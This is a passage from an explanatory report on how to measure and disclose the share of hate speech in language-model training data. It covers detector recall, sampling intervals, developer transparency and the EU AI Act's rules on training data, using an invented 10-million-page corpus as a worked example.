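The advice to developers also conflicts. Yahia and colleagues conclude that reducing bias requires changes during pretraining, because post-training leaves much of it intact. Li and colleagues recommend treating the choice of data as an experiment and keeping some toxic text if it makes the assistant easier to correct. Both could be right about the behaviour they studied. Toxic language is fairly easy to recognise, so preference training can target it directly. Stereotypes are spread over many harmless sentences, and training on pairs of answers may do little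 to make the less stereotyped answer more likely. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring both toxic writing and stereotypes, before and after post-training, in the same set of models trained on different shares of toxic text.

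## Reporting a share and checking someone else's

Readers can use a published percentage of harmful text only if they know how the auditor arrived at it. The table gives the minimum an auditor should state, with example entries for the invented corpus of 10 million pages.

| Item | Example entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Attacks on people for belonging to a protected group, not counting news reports or quotations | Readers can't tell whether the share covers only hate speech (0.5%) or also offensive pages and pages about hate (4.5%) |
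| Unit | Web pages, including duplicates | Hate speech in 0.1% of sentences can affect anything from 0.1% to 5% of pages |
| Source and date of the texts | Public web pages from March 2026, before filtering | Readers may apply the figure to a later snapshot or a filtered version |
| Sampling | 2,000 pages drawn at random from the whole corpus | A sample from a keyword search would be 15% hateful |
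| Detector and threshold | Name and version of the classifier, threshold of 0.5, 1.4% of pages flagged | At other thresholds, the same classifier flags between 0.17% and 4.4% |
| Reference labels | Three trained annotators per page, with their guidelines and individual votes | Nobody can tell how many flags are wrong or how many hateful pages the detector missed |
| Corrected estimate with interval | 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.27% to 0.92% | Readers may take the flagged 1.4% for the true share |
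| Breakdown by source and group | 5% of pages that mention the minority, 0.3% of other pages | The total is 0.5% whether or not the hate speech is concentrated on one group |

The breakdown usually needs a separate sample. Only about 80 of the 2,000 random pages would mention the minority, and about four of those would be hateful. If the auditor drew another 1,000 pages at random from all the pages that mention the minority and found 50 hateful ones, the interval would run from 3.8% to 6.5%.

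No auditor can do this for every combination of group and content. Díaz and colleagues suggest starting with general questions, such as how much sensitive content there is, and then choosing the associations that matter most for the dataset's intended use. They also recommend recording whether each figure comes directly from the text, like a count of identity terms, or from a classifier's predictions. A hateful share for pages "in African American English", for example, includes errors from both the dialect software and the hate speech detector.

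Publishing the number of harmful pages alongside the share helps because a developer can lower the share without removing any of those pages. Adding 40 million harmless pages to the invented corpus would reduce its hateful share from 0.5% to 0.1% and leave all 50,000 hateful pages in place.

### "Under 0.1% of our corpus is hate speech, so the model is fair"

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a new model. The first half is a measurement, and the missing item most likely to undermine it is the reference labels. Without them, readers can't tell whether the detector flagged few pages because the corpus contains little hate speech or because the detector missed most of it. One of the models that Mendu and colleagues tested found only 3% of the harmful pages. A detector that found the same share of hate speech would catch 1,500 of the 50,000 hateful pages in the invented corpus, or 0.015%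 of all pages. If it raised few false alarms, the developer could report "under 0.1%" for a corpus in which 0.5% of pages are hateful.

The developer would therefore have to show the detector's recall on pages like those in the corpus. The true share can't be higher than the flagged share divided by recall. If the detector flags 0.1% of pages with 80% recall, the true share is at most 0.125%, but with 10% recall it could be as high as 1%.

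Alternatively, people could label a random sample. Eight hateful pages in 16,000 would be just enough to support the claim, because the upper end of the 95% interval would be slightly below 0.1%. The developer would also have to state its definition of hate speech and the unit it counted. If the figure counts sentences, a much larger share of pages could contain hate speech.

Even a correct figure doesn't show whom the hate speech is about. If 9,000 of the 10 million pages (0.09%) were hateful, and 8,000 of those were among the 400,000 pages that mention a minority, hate speech would be nearly 200 times as common on pages that mention a minority as on the rest.

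The experiments give little support for concluding that a model will treat people equally because its training data has a low share of harmful content. A model can learn to associate engineers with men from sentences that no hate speech detector would flag. Post-training can also change the result that the share seemed to predict. In the 4chan experiment, the model trained without 4chan posts was more toxic after post-training than the one trained with 10%.

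"Fair" has no definite meaning until the developer names a task, the groups to compare and a criterion. The developer then has to test the finished product. For a hiring tool, the developer could compare scores for applications that differ only in the applicant's name. For a comment filter, the developer could compare error rates across groups. For a chatbot, the developer could ask the same questions about different groups and have people check the answers for insults and stereotypes.

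The developer has no support for the conclusion about fairness without such a test, however accurate the 0.1% is. A good test would also make the 0.1% unnecessary for arguing that the model is fair at that task.

### What developers disclose

Most outsiders can't carry out these checks, because developers publish too little. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and their data. They searched the reports for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted the filtering methods they found into eight types, including choosing trusted sources, blocking certain websites, running a toxicity classifier and following a company's own safety policy. Their overview covers 37 models or model families. They found no mention of a filtering method for ten of these, three of which are GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

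They also concluded that descriptions of filtering have become vaguer. The developers of early models such as BERT mostly ignored harmful content, and some later teams published their filters and data in full. More recent reports nominally follow documentation templates but tend to describe filtering in very general terms. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, says little more than that the developers used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text.

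This finding comes from reading the reports, not from counting the details given each year, and the newest models in the overview date from 2024. Stranisci and Hardmeier also used different leaderboards to find older and newer models, so part of the change may come from a shift towards commercial products. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could check a filter from a description like Gemma's.

Some developers have published a share, as Meta did for Llama 2 (about 0.2% of documents were toxic). The developers of Apertus, a family of Swiss language models, have gone further by making the training data reproducible. This allowed Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, to build a search index of 8.6 trillion tokens, more than half of the 15.2 trillion used in training. They explain that the Apertus developers filtered toxic text in nine languages,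 with a separate classifier for each, and did not filter languages with little available text.

They searched the index for slurs, obscenities and the names of dangerous chemicals. They report how many times each term occurs instead of its share of the text, because earlier research suggests that what a model memorises depends on the number of occurrences. Counts make sense for instructions on making a chemical weapon, which are no less dangerous in a larger corpus. Counts are less useful for comparing the amount of abuse across languages, because one of the word lists has 403 English terms and only 22 in Kabyle, a language of Algeria, and the amount of text in each language also differs. Because the data are open, another researcher can calculate a share or use a different list.

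Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found four, for Apertus, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Polish model Bielik and the image generator Bria, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement hadn't begun then, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, so the large companies may have published some since.

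The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points. Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. The scores measure how well a developer filled in the official form, which has no field for the share of harmful text, so a developer could get full marks without having measured that share.

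### Datasheets and data cards

Documentation templates existed before the EU's form. A datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the texts, and what people should use it for. Its questions cover many of the items in the table, including sources, sampling and known errors, but creators can answer most of them in words.

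A data card is a shorter summary for people who are deciding whether to use a dataset. Google Research's *Address "Fairness"*, a guide to writing one, advises creators to explain which definition of fairness they used, what they assumed, which skews they know about and what they did about them. It also recommends choosing thresholds by considering how a product might fail in practice. By that standard, a 0.1% share of harmful content might be acceptable in data for a model that sorts invoices but not in data for a children's story generator.

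According to the guide, a dataset can be unfairly biased by misrepresenting society or by accurately representing a biased society. An auditor who finds that a corpus matches the population has ruled out only the first problem. The guide also warns creators not to treat the card as a definitive assessment of fairness.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act requires some developers to look for bias in their data, but its rules on training data set no maximum share of harmful text. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to:

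- affect people's health and safety,
- have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or
- lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, much as Jacobs and Wallach recommend for any measurement. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

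Article 10 doesn't attach a number to any of this, so a provider can't comply just by reporting a low share of hate speech. Data for a hiring tool could contain no hate speech and still fail because they include hardly any older applicants.

These rules don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

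| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including summaries of training content | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Providers do not yet know whether any of the others will explain "appropriate statistical properties" in more detail.

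Breaking results down by group to test for discrimination often requires data on ethnicity, religion or health, which EU law normally restricts. The amendment's new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do. They must protect the data, delete them afterwards and not give other parties access. Other developers and users of AI systems may do the same under these conditions but don't have to. The ban on sharing protects privacy but will probably make it harder for outside auditors to repeat a test.

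For general-purpose models, the Act requires a public summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Developers have to give:

- the amount of text, in one of three ranges (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more),
- the names of large public datasets,
- the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10% by size, and
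- a general description of how they avoided or removed illegal content.

The form doesn't require developers to report the share of hateful text before or after filtering. Its section on illegal content leaves out abuse that is offensive but lawful. One stated aim of the summary is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. But developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, so outsiders can't work out from the summary how much a forum or a news site contributed.

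A developer who doesn't publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation, including their methods for detecting bias, but they don't have to publish it.

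### The case for publishing an imperfect share

With so little information available, even a rough share can be worth publishing because it can reveal gross problems. Suppose a developer accidentally adds an extremist forum to the invented corpus, and the hateful share rises from 0.5% to 5%. The share of pages the detector flags would rise from 1.4% to about 5%. Because of the detector's errors, the flagged share isn't generally a good estimate of the prevalence, but the developer would notice the jump.

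Repeated measurements can also show smaller changes, as long as the auditor keeps the detector, threshold and definition the same and checks whether the mix of sources has shifted. Developers sometimes change or withdraw detectors, as with Perspective, so a fixed sample of pages with human labels is useful. The auditor can run the old and new detectors on that sample to see how much of a change comes from the software.

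Publication also lets others find mistakes. When Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four organisations whose summaries they had assessed, the Apertus team confirmed the problems and said it would take them into account in its next summary. According to Díaz and colleagues, audits have also led creators to withdraw datasets, including LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images in which researchers found child sexual abuse material.

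That case also shows the danger of treating a low share as proof that a dataset is safe. In a dataset of five billion images, 5,000 images of abuse would be 0.0001% of the total, but no reasonable person would call the dataset safe.

If customers or regulators start to reward low percentages of harmful text, developers will have a reason to choose a detector that misses much of it, pad the corpus with harmless text, or delete whole categories of pages. C4's blocklist removed 42% of the documents that software had identified as African American English, and readers could not have learned this from a drop in the share of harmful text.

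The best protection is probably to claim only what the auditor measured. The developer in the example could write: "Annotators found hate speech, as defined in our guidelines, on 8 of 16,000 random pages from our corpus (0.05%, 95% interval 0.03% to 0.1%). We separately report tests of how the model treats different groups."
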